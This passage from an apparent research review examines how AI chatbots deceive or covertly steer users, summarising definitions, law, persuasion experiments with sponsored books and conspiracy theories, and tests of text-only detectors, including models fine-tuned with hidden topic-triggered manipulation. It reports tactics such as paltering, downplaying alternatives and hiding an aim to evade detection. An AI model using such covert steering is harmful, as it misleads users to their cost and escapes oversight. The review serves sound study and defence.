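Biologists describe deception even in animals to which few people would attribute intentions. For example, some female fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, borrows this functional approach and defines an AI system as deceptive when its signals lead someone to form false beliefs and to act in ways that benefit the system. The savings reply easily meets the first condition. It meets the second only if we count a higher score in training as a benefit to the chatbot, because the deposits benefit the bank.

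A stricter functional account, from philosophers who study signalling, requires that the signal persist *because* it misinforms. This separates two cases that the looser definition treats alike. If the chatbot left out the size of the fee by mistake and nobody noticed, the error persists through neglect. If soft wording survived training because raters underestimated the fee, the wording persists because it misinforms. Applying this test doesn't require attributing a mind to the chatbot, but it does require knowing how training selected the wording, which the developer may be able to find out but the customer can't.

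The functional account agrees with Ward's definition on the two approval cases, but the two can disagree elsewhere. For example, a chatbot might keep using a soft phrase after its developer has stopped rewarding it. The phrase is deceptive on the functional account, because the chatbot acquired it through the false beliefs it caused. It is not deceptive under Ward's behavioural test, because guaranteeing those beliefs now would not change the chatbot's behaviour.

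Broader definitions are less precise. Park and colleagues, for example, define AI deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) accepts that this definition is useful for classifying risks but finds it too coarse to explain why a model behaved as it did. A model may repeat a popular misconception without any deceptive purpose, because its training text made the false version more likely.

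### Indifference to the truth

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes a speaker who is neither honest nor lying. A liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs about them. In a passage reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter instead misrepresents his "enterprise", meaning what he is up to, and that his statements need not be false. The paper *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) applies this idea to language models. It calls bullshit "hard" when it involves an active attempt to deceive and "soft" when it involves only a lack of concern for truth, and argues that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit.

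*The Polite Liar* (2025) attributes the indifference to the training process, arguing that reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone rather than truth. This is too strong as a general claim, because raters who can check an answer will often prefer the correct one, and the reward then favours accuracy. But it does fit raters who compare replies about savings without seeing the terms. Liang and colleagues measure indifference with a "Bullshit Index" and report that this kind of training is associated with greater indifference.

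Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, agrees that models can bullshit, meaning that they can answer factual questions without first assessing whether the answer is true. She argues that suitable guardrails can prevent this, so whether the charge holds depends on how developers built the particular system. *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, in Times Higher Education, objects that the label reflects a misunderstanding of both the technology and Frankfurt, whose project was moral.

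In the savings example, an indifferent chatbot would describe a fee of 10 days' interest and a fee of 180 days' interest in the same vague terms. If a chatbot instead states small fees exactly and is vague only about large ones, its wording depends on the truth in a way that helps to hide it. This is closer to Frankfurt's liar than to his bullshitter, because a liar has to keep track of the facts to conceal them. Telling the two apart requires comparing many replies about different fees.

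### Judging the statement instead of the speaker

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) try to avoid these questions about the speaker. They reserve "lie" for a false statement strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure to make it true. But the standard they propose for AI systems concerns *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Whether a statement is negligent depends on what information the system had, what contemporary AI can understand, and what standards of evidence apply to the subject, not on why the system made the statement.

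If a bank's chatbot processes terms that include an exit fee and then tells the customer there is none, the statement is negligent, whether the cause was carelessness, a sales instruction or training. If the bank's own page gave last year's interest rate without indicating that it was out of date, the chatbot could hardly have detected the error, and Evans and colleagues would not penalise it for repeating the rate.

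They also consider requiring honesty instead, meaning that a system should assert only what it believes. One objection is that a developer could escape the rule by building a system whose beliefs nobody can identify. Another is that if training rewards both honesty and asserting a useful falsehood, the system could earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. They compare a network of AI systems to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know is untrue, in which case the company has arguably lied even though she has not.

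The savings reply passes the standard Evans and colleagues propose, because every sentence in it is true. They also want AI systems to avoid misleading people with true statements, but they consider that goal too vague for a first enforceable standard. As a partial remedy, they suggest asking the system whether a trusted third party would judge its earlier statement misleading. If the chatbot answered "no", that answer could itself be a negligent falsehood. The remedy depends on the customer being suspicious enough to ask and the chatbot already being fairly truthful.

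### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

The same disagreements arise over manipulation, which covers more than false beliefs. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed earlier definitions and found that they vary along four axes. The table applies each axis to the savings reply.

| Axis | Question about the savings reply | What an outsider would need |
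|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Did leaving customers with a false idea of the fee increase the system's reward in training? | The training data and the reward |
| Intent | Can we understand the wording as the result of something like planning for a deposit? | Repeated access under changed conditions, or access to the model's internals |
| Covertness | Was the customer unaware of how the chatbot was steering her? | Interviews with customers |
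| Harm | Is she worse off than she would otherwise have been? | Her losses, and an estimate of what she would have done instead |

An outsider can make the most progress on covertness and harm, but neither is simple to measure. Asking people whether a system influenced them can prompt them to say yes. Measuring harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and people change their minds for reasons unrelated to any chatbot. The comparison is fairly easy for the savings customer, because we can work out what she would have earned in an account without the fee. If someone's political views have shifted, even choosing the comparison involves a value judgement.

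Incentives are usually hidden in company records, though outsiders can make a reasonable guess from a bank's business model. Carroll and colleagues analyse incentives with causal diagrams. A system has an incentive to influence a customer's beliefs if a path runs from the system's action through those beliefs to its reward. It may never act on that incentive, perhaps because training was too short for it to discover the tactic. Carroll and colleagues include intent in their account partly to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives.

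A definition that doesn't require intent can also include accidents. A system in training often tries actions at random, and one of these might happen to be covert, harmful and rewarded. Carroll and colleagues think calling a single occurrence manipulation would be too lax. They also concede that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it is enough to count.

Covertness is harder to drop, because it separates manipulation from open persuasion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation by an AI system as covertly steering a user towards an objective that the system hides from her. This definition could be too narrow to cover the savings chatbot. If the bank labels it "sales assistant", the customer knows its objective, but not that it is playing down the fee.

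### What intent is needed for

If the customer withdraws after 90 days, she loses £111 of her savings in all four versions, regardless of how the reply came about. This is the main case for leaving intent out of the definition of deception. A definition based on effects protects her without requiring anyone to decide whether chatbots have aims, and it gives a company no reason to avoid finding out what its system is doing. Jones and Bergen, who use "deception" in this broad sense, point out that even ordinary errors matter if the concern is the pollution of public information.

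Intent matters more for predicting what the system will do next. Suppose the bank bans the phrase "a charge linked to interest". A chatbot that had misread the terms may improve once someone sets them out more clearly, but one that uses soft wording to win deposits is likely to find another soft phrase. Jones and Bergen call this *strategic deception*, in which a system can produce accurate output but misleads selectively when rewards or instructions favour doing so. A definition that ignores the difference would group a system that makes random mistakes with one that will look for ways around each correction, although they need different remedies.

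Defenders of an effects-based definition can accept all of this and still deny that deception should require intent. An investigator can establish that the reply misleads before asking why, just as a doctor can diagnose a fever before finding the infection. Those who require intent can answer that the word "deception" already implies wrongdoing. People who hear that a chatbot deceived a customer will assume that it was trying to, and they may expect it to do so again. That is a reason to call the reply "misleading" until someone has established why the system wrote it.

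People can be responsible for a system that has no intentions, so blame is a separate matter from intent. Carroll and colleagues stress that describing a system's intent does not excuse its designers. They also mention the philosopher Baron's view that a manipulator need not be aware of an intent to manipulate, and need only pursue an aim while being reckless about the means. A bank that tells its chatbot to bring in deposits and never checks how it does so fits this description.

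### What the law asks

Legislators have mostly avoided making intent the only test. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The words "or the effect" mean a regulator does not have to show that anyone wanted the distortion. According to recital 29, the company need not have intended the harm either.

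The word "purposefully" still applies to the techniques, but what it requires of a machine is less clear. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before legislators had agreed the final text, draws on Carroll and colleagues to propose that manipulation is purposeful if it forms a systematic pattern that brings about an outcome, and incidental if it happens by chance. The chatbot that learned to soften bad news could then count as purposefully manipulative, although nobody planned it, while the one that misread the terms once would not. Even so, the ban might not cover the savings reply, because a loss of £111 may not count as significant harm.

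The US Federal Trade Commission's test of whether a practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers does not require intent. The misleading point must be material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice, and an exit fee plainly is. The savings reply could therefore be found deceptive under all four histories. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Willis, who notes that most state and federal law on deceptive trade practices does not require intent, but that courts treat proof of it as important evidence. Courts have few precedents for deciding what an algorithm intended. The rules also differ by field and country. Manipulating a financial market is illegal in the United States only if it is intentional, whereas Britain does not require intent.

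Willis also doubts that a reasonable-person test can work for personalised messages. A printed advertisement is the same for everyone, so a court can ask how an ordinary reader would understand it. The chatbot's customer had said that she might need her money in the spring, so the exit fee mattered more to her than to most savers. A court would have to take what she had said into account when judging the reply. It would also need a copy of the conversation, and Willis warns that companies may generate so many versions of a message that they cannot monitor them all or recover them later.

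## Experiments on whether people notice they are being steered

The test in consumer law is how a reasonable person would understand a message, and experiments can measure how real people respond to one. Researchers have measured three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people notice that a system has an aim, whether they resist it, and whether they end up with accurate beliefs. The savings customer could notice that the chatbot is selling and still open the account because 4.5% is a good rate. She could also turn the account down without noticing a sales pitch, or notice the pitch, distrust the whole reply and wrongly conclude that the bank doesn't pay 4.5%.

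### How well people detect lies

Before chatbots existed, psychologists tested whether people can tell when a stranger is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports on 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, about 40 people each judged 16 short messages, most often on video with sound. Usually half of the messages were lies, and the judges had no training or special equipment. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of the truthful messages but only 47% of the lies.

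The lower figure for lies reflects a tendency to believe what people say. Levine (2014) calls this *truth bias*, a passive presumption of honesty that is people's default state. The presumption is sensible where most statements are honest. Suppose people judged the bank chatbot's 10,000 replies at the rates Bond and DePaulo found, and 100 of the replies were misleading. They would catch 47 of them and wrongly accuse about 3,860 harmless ones. Only 1.2% of their accusations would be right, compared with 1% if they picked replies at random.

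Making people more suspicious would not solve this. In experiments where judges caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths (r = −0.53 between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths). Bond and DePaulo conclude that experiments differed mainly in how readily judges suspected a lie, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths.

In some respects, a chatbot's customer has a harder task than the judges did. The judges knew they had to spot lies, whereas nobody prompts a customer to look for steering. People also strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (r = 0.59), according to *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), and fluent chatbots rarely give that impression. If the chatbot palters, misleading her with true statements, she has no false sentence to catch.

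### A bookshop with secret sponsors

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested steering on participants, most of whom had not been told to expect it. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book, which the readers expected to receive afterwards, from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running one of five leading models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b.

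The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the rest, and a participant choosing blindly would pick one 20% of the time.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants choosing one | Detection accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
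| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The conversational format by itself made little difference. The large increase came when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, and the size of the increase did not differ significantly between the five models.

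To measure detection, the researchers asked participants after the task whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. A participant's accuracy was the share of named books that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

Most failures happened because participants did not notice any bias. When the chatbot persuaded without hiding its aim, only 22.3% of participants reported bias, but those who did averaged 80.1% accuracy in naming the sponsored books. Multiplying the two gives the 17.9% in the table. When the chatbot hid its aim, 14.6% reported bias, and those participants averaged 68.0% accuracy.

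Even that 14.6% may overstate how many people noticed the persuasion. About 12% of people using the search page also reported bias, as did about 10% of those who saw neutral descriptions from the chatbot (both calculated from the published figures). Both systems listed sponsored books first, so these participants were not wrong, but covert persuasion raised the rate by only a few percentage points. Every condition included some promotion, so the experiment cannot be used to estimate how often people suspect steering when there is none.

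In the labelled condition, average accuracy was only 35.1%, even though participants had read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and had seen labels on the products themselves. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have noticed the labels without connecting them to bias in the chatbot's advice. The measure also can't distinguish such people from those who missed the labels, because a participant who knew exactly which books were sponsored but thought the advice fair would have answered "no bias" and scored zero.

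Noticing bias is easier than working out what a system is trying to do. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* asks participants to describe in their own words what the AI was trying to achieve, before revealing its hidden incentive. That question comes closer to testing whether readers can infer an aim.

### What concealment costs the persuader

Hiding its aim roughly halved the chatbot's influence. The chatbot that persuaded freely beat the 20% expected by chance by about 41 points, and the one that hid its aim beat it by about 21. The covert chatbot still did much better than either system that only listed sponsored books first. The researchers ran the labelled and covert conditions as a second study, two weeks after the first, so this comparison is between separately recruited groups.

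The models' wording helps explain the loss. When they persuaded freely, they wrote 67 more words about sponsored books than about the others, and they were 65 percentage points more likely to connect a sponsored book to the reader's stated tastes. When told to hide their aim, they reduced these differences to 29 words and 33 points. They also largely stopped giving the other books perfunctory descriptions. Together, the wording features that Salvi and colleagues measured accounted statistically for over 90% of the gap in persuasion between the two conditions.

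Much of the persuasion worked by making the alternatives less attractive. The tactic most strongly associated with a sponsored choice was adding caveats and warnings about the other books, and the second was describing those books flatly. Plainly false claims were rare, and appeared only about 3 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of others. Checking the facts about the book she chose would therefore have helped a reader little, and she would have had to ask why the chatbot was so unenthusiastic about the rest. The models chose these tactics during each conversation, so the associations don't prove that a particular tactic changed anyone's choice.

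Labels and a warning lowered the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, not a statistically significant change. The uncertainty ranges from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so disclosure may have helped somewhat. Participants were clearly better at noticing the steering than at resisting it. The labels and warning nearly doubled detection accuracy, but most participants still chose a sponsored book.

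Sponsorship was random, so a sponsored book may still have suited the reader. Participants could swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five points in all three persuasion conditions. Salvi and colleagues interpret the similar rates across conditions as evidence of genuine conviction. But an inflated description could have produced that conviction, and the experiment did not measure whether participants' beliefs about the books were accurate. Choosing a savings account would also be a more serious decision than choosing an e-book that costs less than $10.

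### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories give researchers a better way to measure accuracy, because most of them are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 took part. They then had a short conversation with a model that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory, and rated their confidence again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories discussed in the first three experiments as false.

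| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The models were allowed to invent evidence unless the researchers required accuracy. On average, they raised belief in conspiracy theories about as effectively as they lowered it, but accurate arguments produced large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

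GPT-5.2, by contrast, usually argued against a theory when told to promote it, and participants' belief fell by 14 points. This result depends on what the model would write, so it provides little evidence about whether readers could have resisted its persuasion.

Participants rated the misleading model more favourably in several respects. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 for the model arguing against the theory. They also thought it gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10) and found it more collaborative. Trust in generative AI rose in both groups, slightly more after the misleading conversations. RLHF trains models on this kind of approval, and can lead evaluators to accept more wrong answers than they did before the training.

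These ratings partly reflect the choice of topic. Participants had picked theories that they found somewhat plausible, so the model arguing for the theory agreed with them more often. Their ratings of bias are more informative. On a scale from −2 to 2, these averaged 0.14 for the misleading model and 0.19 for the other, which is no meaningful difference. In one sense participants were right to rate the two alike, since the researchers had told both models to persuade. Even if participants had detected that aim perfectly, they could not have used it to work out which model was misleading them.

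In other research, accurate messages had an advantage. Setionago (2026), in *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*, reports on four large experiments in which truthful messages were more persuasive than false ones and people were more likely to share them. In the fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Arguments against a conspiracy theory greatly reduced participants' stated willingness to post in support of it, while arguments in favour had little effect on posting, even where they had raised belief.

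### Corrections and an instruction to be accurate

After each misleading conversation, the researchers told participants that the model had probably given them false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o, given the transcript and the original instructions, then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. With standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below that level.

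This shows that the false beliefs could be reversed soon after they formed. Participants received both the admission and the rebuttal, so it is unclear which did more to correct them. The correcting model also had access to the first model's exact instructions, which a bank's customer would not have.

When the model argued for a conspiracy theory, telling it to use only accurate arguments reduced the share of its checkable claims that were clearly false from 22.8% to 5.9%. The instruction also reduced the average rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6. The model's arguments against conspiracy theories remained about as effective as before.

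Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the model failed to promote a theory as instructed. This happened in 14.8% of its attempts, and in these cases it often argued against the theory as it set out accurate facts. When it did promote the theory, its effect on belief was 64% of standard GPT-4o's. In the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by about 5 points. Costello and colleagues interpret this as paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

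### Warnings about persuasion by AI

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (September 2026, not yet peer reviewed), Orchinik and Rand tested whether it helps to warn people beforehand. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans gave their views on a political question, talked to a model and answered again. The model usually argued against the participant's starting position. Some participants first read a general warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that models may stress one side of an issue.

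Across both experiments, warnings reduced the average change in attitude by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). But without a warning, attitudes moved an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and warnings reduced this by about 2.1 points, or only a quarter. The two averages weight the results differently, so the estimate of "about half" is less secure than it looks, despite the narrow confidence interval.

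The second experiment tested whether it helps people to know what the model has been instructed to do. One group read only the general warning. Another also read that the researchers had instructed this model to persuade them to agree, or disagree, with the question they were about to discuss. Compared with no warning, the general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5. The difference between the two warnings was not statistically significant (p = 0.86).

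Knowing the aim may still make a difference. The published test implies a margin of error of about three points either way on the difference between the warnings, which is nearly as large as the effect of either warning. The specific warning may also have told people little that they could not soon see for themselves, since a model that keeps arguing for a higher minimum wage reveals its position within a few messages. The savings chatbot's customer would learn more from being told that the chatbot was instructed to win deposits, because its replies are phrased as neutral information.

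*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared two disclosure cards for a chatbot arguing about a policy, identical except that one also stated the chatbot's persuasive purpose and practices. Here, by contrast, the added statement did help: participants who saw it were persuaded less and were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them. The study found no significant evidence that the effect depended on whether they had supported the policy beforehand.

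The two results suggest that people benefit from learning that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them, and that learning which way it will argue adds less. This could explain why disclosure had so little effect in the bookshop. A "Sponsored" label identifies a promoted product but doesn't reveal that the chatbot is playing down the other four. The tasks also differed, in that participants in the political task had opinions to defend, while someone choosing a book may happily accept a sponsored recommendation.

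*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment designed to measure whether people notice manipulation separately from whether they resist it. Participants see 28 messages from an AI assistant, 10 of which contain scripted manipulative tactics. The researchers record whether participants flag each message, whether they make the decision it favours, and whether they later report having been aware of manipulation. A participant who flags a message but still makes the decision it favours would count as having noticed the tactic without resisting it.

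### Whether warnings leave beliefs more accurate

A warning that makes people resist misleading chatbots could also make them resist accurate ones. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in generative AI (a change of −0.8 points on a 100-point scale, interval −2.4 to 0.7). But they did not test whether warned participants became less willing to believe accurate information. They also chose political questions on which both sides have reasonable arguments, so a smaller change of opinion doesn't necessarily mean that people's opinions were more accurate. They call for research on how to reduce manipulation while keeping the benefits of accurate AI.

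Distrust may also make people resist accurate information. Boston College describes experiments in which 1,181 participants knew exactly how accurate each claim was, yet still called claims false more often when they judged that the source intended to deceive. In an exploratory analysis of all four conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI less were less swayed by both falsehoods and corrections.

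Standard GPT-4o moved belief 11.9 points towards conspiracy theories when it argued for them and 12.9 points away when it argued against them. If the theories are false and a warning halved both effects, a reader's belief would end up about 6 points closer to the truth after a misleading conversation than without the warning, but about 6.5 points further from it after an accurate one. The warning would therefore make beliefs more accurate on average only if more than 52% of such conversations were misleading. Nobody has shown that warnings reduce both effects equally, and a warning that mainly affected misleading conversations would help even if a smaller share were misleading.

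The corrections in the conspiracy experiments were more selective. In the fourth experiment, the researchers also gave a corrective conversation to participants who had heard arguments against a theory. The corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations and preserved the effect of the accurate ones. Unlike a general warning, they identified which claims were false, as tools for checking claims try to do.

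## Tests of detectors that read only the text

A bank's chatbot may send thousands of replies a day, too many for people to check for misleading claims, and people who judge messages one at a time do little better than chance at spotting lies. An automated detector can read every reply. The simplest kind uses only the text the customer sees, not the account's terms or the chatbot's instructions.

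### Cues, classifiers and judges

The oldest detectors count linguistic cues that psychologists have suggested might accompany lying. Inventing a story takes effort, so liars may use simpler sentences and fewer words that draw distinctions, such as "but" and "except". They may avoid "I" to distance themselves from the lie. They may also describe fewer sights and places, because they have no memory to draw on, and leave out details that somebody could check. A program can count most of these cues using a dictionary that sorts words into categories.

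A *trained classifier* learns from labelled examples to distinguish two groups of texts. Its input can be counts of cues or an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text. The classifier requires no theory of lying, but it will use any difference between the groups, including their subject matter.

An *LLM judge* is a language model used to classify text. It works from a written instruction instead of training examples, so an auditor can change what it looks for by editing that instruction.

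Each method might flag the savings reply as vague, because it says a charge "may apply" without giving a figure. But a bank with vague terms could honestly send the same sentence, and none of the three methods can rule this out without access to the terms.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with *F1*, which combines precision *P* with recall *R*, the share of positive cases that the detector catches:

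$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The hypothetical detector described earlier catches 90% of misleading replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Its F1 is 0.92 on a test set that is half misleading, but 0.26 on the bank's chatbot, where 1% of replies mislead. A detector that flags every text in a half-and-half test set scores 0.67, so a seemingly respectable F1 may reflect little ability to tell misleading texts from harmless ones. Some researchers avoid this problem by using *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for each class. Random guessing gets a macro F1 of about 0.5 when the classes are equally common.

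### Arguing against one's own beliefs

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, tested whether cues to deception remain when a writer's honesty is separated from the truth of the claim. They count a text as deceptive if its author argues for a claim they do not believe, whether or not the claim is true. Their three collections, called DEFABEL, contain 2,803 short arguments in German and English.

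In the first collection, participants argued for a statement and then reported whether they believed it. Arguing for a claim can change a person's mind, so the two later collections recorded beliefs first. Each participant read ten statements, chose the one they believed most strongly and explained why. They then wrote one argument for it and one for its opposite. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said that the texts would appear in a public forum.

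One pair of statements concerned camels, whose humps store fat. The labels work like this:

| | Argues that humps store fat | Argues that humps store water |
|---|---|---|
| Writer believes they store fat | Truthful | Deceptive |
| Writer believes they store water | Deceptive | Truthful |

A detector for misleading text should flag every argument in the right-hand column, because anyone who accepts one will be wrong about camels. To match DEFABEL's labels, a detector must instead distinguish sincere from insincere arguments for the same claim.

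None of the usual cues correlated significantly with deception in any of the three collections. Each collection had roughly a thousand texts, and the study corrected strictly for testing many cues, so it could have missed correlations below about 0.1. But a cue that weak would rank a deceptive text above a truthful one only about 56% of the time.

Trained classifiers and language models also scored close to chance. The language models' best macro F1 scores on DEFABEL were mostly between 0.53 and 0.57. One prompt reached 0.73, but largely because the model labelled everything deceptive.

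Earlier studies had reported much better results, and Velutharambath and colleagues reproduced some of them. On an older collection, in which people argued for and against their real opinions on issues such as abortion, trained classifiers scored between about 0.7 and 0.8. The team argues that such successes probably depend on patterns created by how the texts were collected. The cues were inconsistent across collections. For example, a measure of "authentic" language was associated with honesty in opinion pieces but with deception in personal stories.

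The changing cues are good evidence that a detector trained on one collection may fail on another, but weaker evidence that the earlier detectors had found nothing real. The researchers tested classifiers on topics absent from the training data, so the classifiers had learned more than how people discuss abortion. The cues may differ because faking an opinion affects language differently from faking a personal story. DEFABEL also asked both sincere and insincere writers to be convincing, which may have removed differences that would appear elsewhere. Velutharambath and colleagues write that in such a task "the liar and the debater may be linguistically indistinguishable".

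With a simple prompt, the language models tended to call texts truthful, as human judges do. The prompt stated that the author's intention mattered more than factual accuracy, but the models often appealed to accuracy anyway when explaining their answers. Their judgements of accuracy were also unreliable. Mistral-7B, a small open model, praised one text for accurately explaining that camels store water in their humps, and another for correctly explaining that they do not. Asking small models to reason step by step pushed them towards calling texts deceptive. Larger models again called most texts truthful, and their scores improved little.

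### From human writers to chatbots

The people who wrote DEFABEL's texts were paid volunteers with little to lose. The theories behind the cues concern human effort, memory and fear of exposure, so there is no obvious reason to expect a language model to leave the same traces. The absence of these cues in DEFABEL therefore doesn't show that misleading AI text has no traces of its own. One model following one instruction may well write more uniformly than hundreds of people, which would make its text easier to detect.

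*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested AI assistants that had an objective to pursue with customers, some of which were also told to hide it. A detector that read only the assistants' replies reached an AUROC of 0.955 on covert replies when trained on covert replies, but only 0.612 when trained on openly pushy ones. The covert replies did contain traces of the hidden objective, but a detector trained on openly pushy replies was poor at finding them.

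Models can also hide an objective in more than one way. The open-source models pushed the objective in 54.1% of replies when they did not have to conceal it, and in 26.2% when they did. The rate was 41.6% when they were told to hide it by writing like a caring friend, and 21.4% when they were told to hide it behind plain, calmly stated facts. An auditor who trains a detector on one of these styles cannot be sure that a bank will use the same one.

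DEFABEL's more basic difficulty applies to any writer, including an AI, because no detector can separate an honest chatbot from one instructed to sell by reading a sentence that both produce. How researchers collect texts may be a greater concern for AI, because researchers often generate the misleading examples with one prompt and the harmless examples with another. A classifier can then succeed by learning any pattern that only one of the prompts happened to produce.

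### Toning down persuasive text

In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) studied how the style of AI-written persuasion affects detection. Their benchmark, Persuaficial, contains about 65,000 generated texts in six languages. To build it, they started with human-written texts that other researchers had labelled persuasive, including news paragraphs, diplomats' posts on X and arguments from a Reddit forum. Four language models then produced new versions in four ways: paraphrasing the text, making its persuasion subtler, making it stronger, or writing a new persuasive text from a factual summary of the original.

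The same four models judged the texts without any training examples. The table shows the average change in their F1 on English texts, compared with the human-written originals.

| Type of AI text | Average change in F1 |
|---|---:|
| Paraphrase | −0.67% |
| Subtler persuasion | −20.42% |
| Stronger persuasion | +5.33% |
| Fresh text from a summary | +9.75% |

These are relative changes. The largest drop was 46%, when GPT-4.1 Mini's F1 on the news texts fell from 0.74 to 0.40 as the persuasion became subtler. The smallest was 5%, for one judge on the Reddit arguments. Scores also fell with subtler persuasion in German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian.

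The smaller falls in score don't necessarily indicate a better judge. Half the texts in each test were persuasive, so flagging everything would score 0.67. The four judges did no better than that on the human-written Reddit arguments, scoring between 0.62 and 0.67. If a judge already flags nearly everything, its score has less room to fall when the persuasion becomes harder to see.

The larger falls also have two possible explanations. Models told to make the persuasion "more subtle and harder to detect" may have hidden it while keeping its force, or they may have weakened it. Annotators checked 400 of the generated English texts and found that nearly all contained persuasion and followed the instructions. But nobody measured whether the subtler versions changed readers' minds as much as the originals.

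Modzelewski and colleagues also compared 196 features of style. The subtler versions used "might" and plain declarative sentences more often than the human-written texts. The stronger ones used more comparatives and superlatives. In general, the AI texts had a more varied vocabulary and repeated fewer words. Those traits could help someone recognise AI authorship, but an honest AI summary may share them.

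Detecting persuasion is a different task from detecting misleading text. The benchmark counts a text as persuasive if it uses language in a specific way to influence readers. An accurate appeal to wear a seat belt would meet this definition, but the savings reply might not, because most of it reads like neutral information. A bank that used a perfect persuasion detector could therefore remove its honest advertisements and keep its misleading summaries.

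### Ten kinds of "hidden intention"

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) studied something closer to covert influence in *Unknown Unknowns*. They defined ten categories of "hidden intentions", including strategic vagueness, false claims of expertise, commercial and political manipulation, emotional pressure and disinformation.

To get texts with known labels, the researchers made two small open models misbehave on particular topics. In the commercial category, one version promoted Mercedes whenever someone asked about cars but answered other questions normally, and another promoted Lenovo in answers about laptops. For emotional manipulation, one version made people feel guilty about food and another made them feel guilty about work. The researchers used ChatGPT to generate 400 prompts for each category, about half of which triggered the behaviour. Three annotators checked a tenth of the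 replies, and their majority verdict matched the intended label in 87.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the category.

The researchers then trained a classifier for each category on embeddings of the prompts and replies. These classifiers did very well on new examples from their training topic. On the second topic, they often flagged harmless answers that resembled the training topic. A second set of classifiers, also trained on harmless answers from the second version, mostly failed to detect the same manipulation there, with F1 below 0.15 in several categories.

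That last test was hard because the only examples these classifiers had seen from the second version were harmless, which may have taught them to treat that version as safe. Still, an auditor would face a similar problem if a chatbot behaved well while the auditor collected examples but later started promoting a new product.

### Judges that don't know what to look for

Srivastav and colleagues hoped that LLM judges would rely less on topic. They tested ten judges in two conditions, either describing in the prompt the particular manipulation to look for or asking only whether the reply contained any hidden manipulation. They later gave three judges all ten descriptions at once. The table shows each judge's false positive rate on harmless replies, followed by its false negative rate on manipulative ones.

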